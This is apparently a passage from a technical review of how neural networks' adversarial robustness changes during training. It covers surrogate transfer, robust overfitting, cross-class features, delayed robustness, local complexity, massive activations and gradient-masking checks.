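Zhang and Meng tested the idea on three small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits and two for CIFAR-10, each trained for 50 epochs. They attacked the networks with four steps of PGD at 8/255. They report that the spread of ψ and the spread of its slope moved in opposite directions during training, and that there was a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. This is further evidence that vulnerability can grow during training, but it does not show that the inequality is the cause, because the experiments did not separate precision from training time or confidence.

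A later version of the theory weakens the claim that the trade-off is inevitable. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) add a term for the correlation between inputs and gradients, and attribute fragility to operating close to the bound. They report improving robustness without adversarial training by masking, during training, the parts of the input that contribute most to this correlation. If so, a network's vulnerability depends on how it was trained, and the inequality alone cannot predict it.

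### Early stopping and transfer

An attacker who cannot inspect a target network can attack a substitute, called a surrogate, and then try the altered images on the target. Surrogates work better if their training stops early. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, trained a ResNet-50 surrogate on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and tested its adversarial examples on ten fully trained networks. With a budget of 4/255, examples from the fully trained surrogate fooled the targets 56.1% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a surrogate stopped about a third of the way through. On ImageNet the figures were 17.8% and 20.0%.

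Earlier researchers had explained this by proposing that networks learn mostly robust features at first and non-robust ones later. Robust features are less specific to one network, so attacks on them should transfer better. If so, attacks from a surrogate trained on data with only robust features should transfer less and less well after the early epochs, while attacks from one trained on data with only non-robust features should transfer better.

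Gubri and colleagues used the modified CIFAR-10 datasets of Ilyas and colleagues to test whether early stopping works by favouring robust features. Whether they trained the surrogate on the robust or the non-robust dataset, transfer peaked between about epochs 50 and 100 and then declined. They also trained a surrogate on ordinary images and attacked targets trained on one robust dataset and three non-robust ones. The same stage of training worked best against all four. Based on both tests, they rejected the robust-feature explanation. The first test is weaker because its non-robust dataset was made by filtering images through an ordinary network, which may also use some robust features. Two of the targets in the second test avoid this problem because they were trained on deliberately relabelled images.

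The learning rate mattered more. Gubri and colleagues' usual schedule divided it by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and transfer jumped right after each drop. They then trained five surrogates, each with a single drop, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked just after the drop in every case, though the peak was smaller when the drop came at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off and never peaked.

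Researchers have proposed that how well attacks transfer from a surrogate network to other networks depends on the surrogate's sharpness, which measures how much its loss rises when its weights change slightly. Sharpness fell abruptly at each drop in the learning rate, then slowly rose as transfer declined. To test the link, they trained surrogates with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the original weights using the gradient computed there. With ρ = 0.3, six times the usual value, attacks from the fully trained surrogate succeeded 85.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 48.8% on ImageNet.

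SAM is better evidence than the timing alone because it changes sharpness directly, but it may change other things too. Sharpness is also an imperfect measure, because doubling one layer's weights in a ReLU network and halving the next layer's changes the sharpness without changing any output. More importantly, these results do not show that a network's own vulnerability grows during training. Transfer measures how well attacks on one network fool others, and a surrogate whose attacks transfer poorly could still be very easy to fool itself.

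### Robust overfitting

Robustness declines more clearly under adversarial training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with PGD at 8/255, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error, the share of images misclassified under attack, briefly fell to 43.2% on the test set after the first learning-rate cut but was 51.4% at the end. Robust error on the training images kept falling, and ordinary test error improved slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. They named this robust overfitting and found it on all four image datasets they tested. SVHN in the table is a set of photographs of house numbers.

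| Dataset | L∞ budget | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Choosing the best epoch using test images could exaggerate the difference, but the effect seems small. With a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop training. The robust error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best epoch.

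Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, which can occur when adversarial training uses a single-step attack. In catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to withstand only that weak attack, and its accuracy against stronger attacks suddenly falls to almost zero, even on the training images. In robust overfitting, the network still withstands attacks on its training images but does worse on new ones.

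The drop in the learning rate first helps and then seems to make the overfitting possible. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules on CIFAR-10, including one that lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs. Robust overfitting occurred with all of them, and none reached as low an error as the sudden drop. On SVHN, where training began at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, overfitting started before any drop. One ImageNet network also became steadily less robust at an unchanged low rate, while another hardly changed until its rate fell. Rice and colleagues suggest overfitting begins once the rate is below some threshold. Smaller weight updates probably let the network fit individual training images in ways that larger updates would keep undoing.

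They also tested common remedies for overfitting on the smaller ResNet, including cutout, mixup and extra data. Cutout hides a square patch of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The extra data were 500,000 images that had no labels until an ordinary classifier assigned them.

| Method | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay | 46.4% | 55.2% |
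| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra data | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Only the extra data did much better than stopping early. Rice and colleagues attribute most of the 6.9-point gap in the last row to large swings in robust error from one epoch to the next, rather than to robust overfitting. Extra data therefore seems to have removed most of the steady decline in robustness, though the result still depended on choosing a good epoch.

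Since then, researchers such as Bartoldson and colleagues have used generated images to raise robust accuracy further. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, note that this takes far more data and computing power. These gains are in peak accuracy, so they do not show how much generated data reduces robust overfitting, the loss of robustness as training continues. The problem remains without extra data. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%.

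### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of cross-class features, which several classes share, as cars and trucks share wheels. Suppose wheels add 2 to the scores for both "car" and "truck", and a rounded roof adds 1 to the score for "car". A photograph of a car then scores 3 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 0 for "bird", which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.35. If the network ignores the wheels and the roof adds 3 instead, the scores become 3, 0 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.09. But if an attack removes the evidence of the roof, the second network scores all three classes equally, while the first still scores "car" and "truck" above "bird".

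On this account, both kinds of feature help early in training, when the loss is high. Later, the shared features prevent the training loss from decreasing further, so the network relies on them less, and robust accuracy on new images falls.

Wei and colleagues measured how much different classes rely on the same units in the layer just before the class scores. For each class, they averaged each unit's contribution to that class's score over attacked test images of the class. They then compared classes by the cosine similarity of these contributions and added up the positive similarities over all ordered pairs of different classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, so the total is at most 90.

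| | Epoch 10 | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total similarity | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| Robust accuracy | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |

The similarity also fell on other datasets, with an L2 attack, and in a vision transformer. It showed no comparable change in the later stages of standard training, so the account does not explain the growing vulnerability that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found.

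The results are correlational, and the accompanying theory does not show causation. It describes a linear classifier for three classes, each with one feature of its own and one shared with each of the other classes. Wei and colleagues prove that adversarial training discards the shared features when the perturbation budget exceeds a threshold, although keeping them would make the classifier more robust. But the theorem compares perturbation budgets, not stages of training. It also uses the average loss over all possible data, so it cannot represent a network that does well on its training images and badly on new ones.

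Their best evidence for a causal link comes from soft labels, which give some probability to other classes. When another network supplied these labels during adversarial training, the similarity stayed nearly the same from the best epoch to the last, and robust accuracy declined less. But soft labels also limit confidence. If the label gives one of two classes a probability of 0.9, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, while with an ordinary label a larger margin always lowers the loss. The smaller decline could therefore come from either the stable similarity or the limit on confidence.

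These measurements also bear on superposition. Late in adversarial training, the classes shared fewer units, but the networks were easier to fool. If overlap between classes were the main cause of vulnerability, one would expect the networks to be harder to fool. However, the measure combines activations with weights, so it does not isolate interference between feature directions. Overlaps in earlier layers could also have changed differently.

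### Time, confidence and the learning rate

As a network trains, it receives more updates, but usually its logits also grow and its learning rate falls. The studies differ in which of these they vary separately.

| Study | Learning rate | Weights and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Not separated from time | Not separated from time |
| Ennadir and colleagues | Same settings in every run | Varied the starting weights |
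| Zhang and Meng | Not separated from time | Not separated from time |
| Gubri and colleagues | Constant, or one drop at five different epochs | Varied weight decay |
| Rice and colleagues | Five schedules | Varied weight decay |
| Wei and colleagues | Not separated from time | Used soft labels, which also limit confidence |

The learning rate is the best-controlled factor in these experiments. Gubri and colleagues found that longer training made transfer worse after the rate dropped, but not when the rate stayed constant. In adversarial training, Rice and colleagues saw robustness decline under every schedule they tested, sometimes without any drop in the rate. Both results make sense if longer training does harm mainly when the rate is low, regardless of how it became low. It is less clear whether this also applies to a standard image classifier's own vulnerability, because Simon-Gabriel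 and colleagues did not compare schedules.

Stronger weight decay did not prevent robust overfitting, and it reduced transfer in Gubri and colleagues' experiments, so restraining the weights is evidently not enough. However, these results do not isolate the effect of growing weights, because weight decay also acts partly like a higher learning rate in the many image networks that use batch normalization. Batch normalization rescales the activations within each layer, so shrinking the weights that feed into it barely changes the network's output but makes each update change the direction of those weights more.

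None of the studies held confidence fixed while varying the length of training. Scaling up all the logits equally would not change any answers, but it would change which images drive the next updates. An image with a margin of 10 contributes a gradient about 6,000 times smaller than one with a margin of 1 and the same slope, so a confident network learns almost entirely from the few images that still have small margins. Growing confidence could therefore bring the decision boundary closer to other images. To separate the effect of confidence from that of training time, an experiment would need to keep the learning rate constant and stop the margins from growing while training continued.

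## Training runs in which robustness appears late

In some experiments, networks become harder to fool when standard training continues long after test accuracy has levelled off. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) first reported this in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* and named it delayed robustness. They treat it as a form of grokking, in which a network improves on new data long after it has fitted its training examples. Earlier researchers had seen grokking mainly in small networks learning arithmetic, or in networks with unusually large starting weights.

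Humayun and colleagues used Adam to train a narrow ResNet18 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, without batch normalization or weight decay. The network's accuracy under PGD attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps it was almost as high as its accuracy on unaltered images. They saw a similar late rise in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in fully connected networks on MNIST, and in a small GPT language model trained on Shakespeare, where the attack changed token embeddings.

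A step is one weight update on one batch of images, and these runs go through their training images hundreds or thousands of times. The MNIST network trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 200, drawn from only 1,000 images. Five steps make an epoch, so the run lasted 20,000 epochs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200,000 steps is about 260 to 2,050 epochs with the batches of 64 to 512 images that Humayun and colleagues tried. The rise in robustness begins between epochs 13 and 102, depending on the batch size.

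### How to compute local complexity

The linear regions of a ReLU network end where some neuron switches on or off. Local complexity estimates how many of these region boundaries pass close to an input. Humayun and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another.
2. Move the input a short distance r, usually 0.005, forwards and backwards along each direction, which gives 50 nearby points.
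3. Pass all 50 points through the network. At each layer, count the neurons that are on for some of the points and off for others.
4. Add up the counts over all layers, then average over about 1,000 inputs.

Suppose the sum a neuron computes before its ReLU is 0.001 at an image, and one of the 50 moves lowers it by 0.003. The neuron switches off, so it counts. A neuron whose sum is 0.2 would stay on at all 50 points and not count.

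The local complexity measure is approximate because later layers can distort the small neighbourhood, but on an MNIST network it followed the same course during training as an exact count of the regions. It is also useful for long runs because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes a network far more confident without changing its local complexity.

### A fall, a rise and a second fall

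In most of the runs, local complexity fell soon after training began. It then rose until the network had fitted its training data, and much later it fell again. The final fall always began before robust accuracy rose.

Local complexity also fell around random points, so the region boundaries had not simply spread into parts of the input space without data. Humayun and colleagues exactly mapped two-dimensional slices of the input space of MNIST networks and found that the region boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In one network, two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices of the same size farther away contained about 33,000 each. Humayun and colleagues call this movement region migration, but they could not explain why it happens so late.

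Robustness depends on how far the decision boundary is from the image, and larger linear regions around the data do not guarantee a large distance. A linear classifier has no region boundaries, yet Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linear behaviour. Suppose an image has a score of 1 and the network changes its answer at zero. If the score falls by 10 per unit of distance, the decision boundary is 0.1 away. If the score stays level for 0.5 units and then drops sharply, it is just over 0.5 away.

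Region migration seems to produce level areas with steep edges, since the maps showed the steepest slopes near the decision boundary. But local complexity is measured with r = 0.005, so a level area only 0.01 units wide would score as low as a wider one. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves it an L2 distance of 1.7, far outside the area measured. A level area also gives a gradient attack little to follow, even if an adversarial example lies just beyond its edge.

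### Why robustness might take so long

Simpler models can show where such a delay might come from. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking occurs in linear regression with weight decay. The model fits its training data early, but its error on new data stays high for a long time before becoming arbitrarily small. The paper also derives bounds on the delay and shows that the training settings can lengthen or remove it.

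A similar process could delay robustness. A linear classifier starts with random weights, and part of its weight vector points in directions along which the data never vary. This leftover part has no effect on the training loss, so plain gradient descent never changes it, but an attacker can exploit it. Suppose the useful part of the weights has length 1 and gives an image a score of 1, while the leftover part has length 3. The image is then 1/√10, or about 0.32, from the decision boundary. If weight decay shrinks the leftover part to length 0.3, the distance grows to 0.96, and accuracy on unaltered data stays the same. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.01, the leftover part loses only 10% of its length in 10,000 steps, but 63% in 100,000.

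Most of the networks that Humayun and colleagues trained had no weight decay, so this process cannot explain their late robustness, but cross-entropy training can have the same effect by enlarging the useful part. If the useful part's length grows from 1 to 10 while the leftover part stays at 3, the distance is again 0.96. The score also grows from 1 to 10, and continued growth eventually causes gradient masking, so the same growth can produce both a real gain in robustness and a false one.

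Prieto and colleagues connect delayed robustness to margin maximization. This cannot be a complete explanation, because Vardi and colleagues proved that margin maximization can lead to fragile networks. Li and colleagues' theorem rules out delayed robustness on clustered data for a long period of training. Both results apply only to perturbations above a certain size, so robustness to smaller ones could still appear late.

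### Local complexity, slopes and weight decay

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, looked for a mathematical link between region boundaries and robustness. They define local complexity slightly differently, as the average density of region boundaries around the data when every neuron's bias includes a little random noise. It is approximately

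sum over neurons i of the average of ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x))

Here zᵢ(x) is the sum that neuron i computes before its bias, ∇zᵢ(x) is the slope of that sum with respect to the input, and ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy bias. A neuron contributes most if it is close to switching and its sum changes steeply. (The full formula leaves out neurons that cannot affect the output.)

Low local complexity provably limits the average slope of a network's output, as long as the later layers do not amplify changes too much. For a network with a single input, a small enough average slope rules out adversarial examples near a confidently classified point. The proof does not extend to images, where an attacker can change the input in thousands of directions.

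Patel and Montúfar's experiments on 1,000 MNIST images only partly fit this account. When they doubled the usual size of the starting weights, local complexity and the average slope fell together late in training, and robust accuracy rose. With ordinary starting weights, robust accuracy still rose as local complexity fell, but the average slope sometimes increased. They attribute this increase to greater amplification in the later layers. Robustness can improve despite a steeper slope if the margin grows even faster, because the distance to the decision boundary is roughly the margin divided by the slope.

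The theory also predicts that weight decay reduces local complexity. Smaller weights mean gentler slopes. Under certain assumptions about late training, local complexity is at most proportional to log(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 would halve this limit. In two-layer networks, Patel and Montúfar found that stronger weight decay lowered the final local complexity and made its late drop begin sooner.

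Humayun and colleagues report the opposite effect for MNIST, where raising weight decay from 0 to 1 delayed the change. Elsewhere in the paper, they say weight decay hastens region migration at some strengths and delays it at others. The two sets of experiments used different networks and strengths, so they do not necessarily conflict. Still, nobody yet knows how much weight decay would make robustness appear earlier in a given network.

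### Bringing the change forward

Weight decay limits slopes only indirectly. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) penalized them directly by adding a term to the training loss for the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input.

Their theory concerns networks whose Jacobian at an input x has the simple form cvᵀ, where c and v are vectors. With no bias terms, the output near x is c multiplied by the single number v · x. An attacker has to make that number negative to change the answer, which takes a perturbation of length at least

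v · x / ‖v‖

This is largest when v points in the same direction as x, where it equals the length of x. Walker and colleagues call such a network aligned and argue that alignment causes delayed robustness.

However, the formula holds only inside one linear region. The distance between two images of different classes can be much smaller than the length of either image, and the network's prediction has to change somewhere between them. The region around each image must therefore end well short of the distance in the formula. Alignment gives the best slope within a region but does not determine the region's width.

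Walker and colleagues, some of whom discovered delayed robustness, tested the method by training a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 9,000 epochs (36,000 steps with batches of 256). They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 4/255. The network became more robust with the Jacobian penalty, but with ordinary weight decay, alignment stayed low and robust accuracy declined as training went on. Very long training is therefore not enough to produce delayed robustness.

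A delayed gain did appear with weight decay on an artificial task. Each input had 40,000 numbers, of which only two determined the label and the rest were faint noise. The network first memorized its 400 examples, then learned the rule, and later became less sensitive to extra noise in the irrelevant numbers. Weight decay made this last change happen earlier. The test used random noise rather than an attack, so it shows that the network learned to ignore irrelevant inputs, much as the leftover weights shrink in the linear example.

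Walker and colleagues report their largest speed-up for ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, with enlarged starting weights and cross-entropy loss, the penalty cut the number of steps needed to reach 85% test accuracy by a factor of 7.56. With squared-error loss, the factor was 1.69.

### Massive activations

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali et al., 2026) proposes that massive activations cause region migration. Massive activations are a few values in a representation that are orders of magnitude larger than the others. Researchers first noticed them in large language models, but Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image classifiers. As training continued, massive activations grew, local complexity fell, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose.

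Their argument starts from the distance between a representation x and the boundary where a neuron with weights w and bias b switches on or off:

distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

Suppose one entry of x is 100 and the other entries form a vector of length 5. A neuron with no bias and a weight vector of length 1 puts a weight of 0.2 on the large entry. That entry contributes 20 to the sum, and the others can cancel at most 4.9 of that, so x is at least 15.1 from the neuron's boundary. If the large entry were only 1, x could lie exactly on the boundary.

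The theorem requires every neuron to put enough weight on the massive entry that the other entries can't cancel it. In this example, that weight must be at least about 0.05. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, a weight vector of length 1 spread evenly across them would put only about 0.03 on each.

The guarantee is harder to extend to a whole network because a change to the input can grow at every layer. If each layer can at most double the change, the distance needed at the twelfth layer is 2,048 times the distance needed at the first. The proof covers fully connected networks in which each layer adds its output to its input, but not attention or normalization layers. It shows only that the network is linear near the data, which is not enough to make it robust.

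To test for a causal link, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen ones. They measured consistency, the share of predictions, correct or not, that an attack leaves unchanged. Pythia 160M is an open language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
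|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| Small vision transformer | Largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| Small vision transformer | Random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT, Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| GPT, Shakespeare | Largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| GPT, Shakespeare | Random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
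| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the massive activations caused the largest drop in consistency in the GPT model, but it also cut that model's accuracy by more than half. A model this damaged may be easy to push from one answer to another for many reasons. Zeroing random activations is a weak control because they are so much smaller. A fairer control would change other activations by the same total amount, or reduce accuracy equally in some other way. The vision transformer provides better evidence, since it lost about a sixth of its accuracy but almost half of its consistency.

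In the digit classifier, the positions of the largest activations differed between classes but not between images of the same class. These activations may therefore carry the evidence for the class, unlike the massive activations in language models, which typically do not depend on the input. Delayed robustness also cannot require massive activations that persist from layer to layer, because these faded with depth in a network without residual connections, yet Humayun and colleagues saw delayed robustness in plain fully connected and convolutional networks.

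Some of this robustness is modest, as the language-model results show. During Pythia 160M's training, accuracy under attack rose along with the massive activations, and a model with 1.4 billion weights followed the same pattern. But the final 160M model kept only 6.6% of its predictions under an attack that could change each number in the token embeddings by at most 0.001.

### Checking for gradient masking

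The colour-image classifiers that Humayun and colleagues trained are especially prone to gradient masking because they were trained for a long time without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues use the term Softmax Collapse for the rounding of the loss to zero. In their runs, it began earlier with smaller training sets, which are easier to fit, and later when the softmax was calculated with 64-bit numbers. Their experiments included no adversarial attacks, so they show that the conditions for masking can arise, but not that masking occurred in the delayed-robustness runs.

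The size of the reported gain is another reason for caution. The smallest budget that Humayun and colleagues tested was 0.03, or about 8/255. At 8/255, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues peaked at 56.8% robust accuracy, about 29 points below its accuracy on unaltered images. A network that nearly closed this gap with standard training would be extraordinary.

The attack also had a weakness at large budgets. On colour images, PGD started from the original image and took ten steps of 0.0156, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.156. It therefore could not use the full budget at the two largest settings, 0.16 and 0.20.

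The MNIST results are less likely to come from numerical saturation. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, the original MNIST networks used squared-error loss, which penalizes outputs that overshoot their targets and so does not favor ever-larger ones. Those networks also had some weight decay.

AutoAttack tests more directly whether softmax saturation explains the late rise in robustness. Humayun and colleagues found that robust accuracy under AutoAttack also rose in a run where ordinary test accuracy improved late. Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack throughout, with ten steps and five restarts for the gradient attacks and 2,000 queries per image for Square Attack. One of the gradient attacks uses the DLR loss, which stays the same if all the logits grow by the same factor, and Square Attack uses no gradients. Softmax saturation alone therefore cannot explain the late rise in their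 image classifiers.

Other kinds of masking remain possible. If the logits barely change around an image, changing the loss does not restore a useful gradient. Square Attack could still succeed because it does not use gradients, but Fahradyan and colleagues ran it with 2,000 queries, fewer than the 5,000 in standard AutoAttack. Their gradient attack took ten steps, while AutoAttack takes 100. They did not run Square Attack on the language models, so those results depend entirely on gradients. Even the full AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, as it did with the defence of Fort and Lakshminarayanan.

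Fahradyan and colleagues also used a much smaller budget. They tested their ResNet18 and vision transformers at 0.0025, which is less than two-thirds of one brightness step and a twelfth of the smallest budget in the original experiments. Late robustness to these very small changes is probably real. It is much less certain that the original ResNet18 was nearly as accurate under attack as on ordinary inputs. A simple test would be to divide that network's logits by a constant and run PGD again, as Croce and Hein did with an earlier defence.

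### Why the two sets of runs might disagree

All the runs below used standard training. (The declines that Rice and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found occurred in adversarial training, which has a different objective.)

| Run | Training images | Length | Attack and L∞ budget | Robust accuracy late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humayun and colleagues, ResNet18 | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | About 260 to 2,050 epochs | PGD, 0.03 or more | Rises |
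| Humayun and colleagues, fully connected | 1,000 from MNIST | 20,000 epochs | PGD, 0.03 or more | Rises |
| Walker and colleagues, weight decay only | 1,024 from CIFAR-10 | 9,000 epochs | AutoAttack, 0.016 | Falls |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Enlarged CIFAR-10 | More than 50 epochs | PGD, 0.0008 | Falls |
| Zhang and Meng | MNIST-style digits and CIFAR-10 | 50 epochs | PGD, 0.031 | Falls |

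Short runs may end before robustness appears. In the runs of Humayun and colleagues, local complexity rose while the network was fitting its training data, and robustness appeared only after local complexity fell again. A 50-epoch run could therefore show growing vulnerability and stop before any recovery. The 9,000-epoch run of Walker and colleagues shows that duration cannot be the whole explanation, unless weight updates matter more than epochs. That run had 36,000 updates, compared with 200,000 for the ResNet18. No one has continued any of the runs with falling robustness to see whether robustness recovers.

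Batch normalization is the best-tested difference between runs that show delayed robustness and runs that don't. When Humayun and colleagues added it to a convolutional network and kept the other settings the same, delayed robustness did not appear during the run. They explain this by the fact that batch normalization subtracts each neuron's average from its sum. Before any learned shift, this places the neuron's switching boundary as close to the data as possible, measured by average squared distance. In a ResNet18 trained with batch normalization on the full ImageNet, local complexity kept rising instead of falling late in training.

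Gradient masking could produce the same result. Batch normalization may slow the growth of the logits, so a network that uses it might seem to lack late robustness only because its gradients never saturate. Running AutoAttack on matched networks with and without batch normalization, at the original budgets, would help separate the two explanations. Layer normalization, which rescales each input's activations separately, did not prevent the late rise in robustness in the transformers that Fahradyan and colleagues trained.

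**Training data.** Increasing the MNIST training set from 1,000 to 60,000 images made delayed robustness appear earlier. Adding randomly labelled images delayed region migration, which fits Nakkiran's finding that a network became fragile when it memorized wrong labels. CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to classify than digits, and 1,024 of them may be too few for a network to do much more than memorize. This could explain why Walker and colleagues' network became less robust, but they did not vary the size of the training set.

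**Budget.** Robustness rose in tests with budgets from 0.0025 to 0.20 and fell in tests with budgets from 0.0008 to 0.031. These ranges overlap, so budget alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Testing the same checkpoints at many budgets would still be useful, because a network could become more robust to tiny input changes and less robust to larger ones.

Gradient masking can make a weak attack fail against a network that isn't robust, so the use of weak attacks mainly casts doubt on reports of delayed robustness. Tests with AutoAttack have confirmed a late rise in robustness in several networks, though only at very small perturbation budgets for those trained on photographs.

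Robust overfitting and the decline in transfer occurred mainly at low learning rates. The delayed-robustness experiments used Adam, and Fahradyan and colleagues list a single learning rate for each type of network, with no drops. A steady rate might therefore help robustness to appear late. However, Walker and colleagues also list a single rate, 0.001, and their network became less robust. Humayun and colleagues found that larger batches made robustness appear earlier. Larger batches make updates less noisy, as a lower learning rate does, so less noise is not always harmful. No experiment has compared learning-rate schedules in a network that shows delayed robustness. Humayun and colleagues left ordinary gradient descent to future work.

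Among the studies with opposite results, Humayun and colleagues and Walker and colleagues used the most similar setups. Both trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for a long time with a version of Adam. They differed in the number of training images, the loss, the use of weight decay and bias terms, and the attack. Changing these one at a time would show which determines whether robustness rises or falls.
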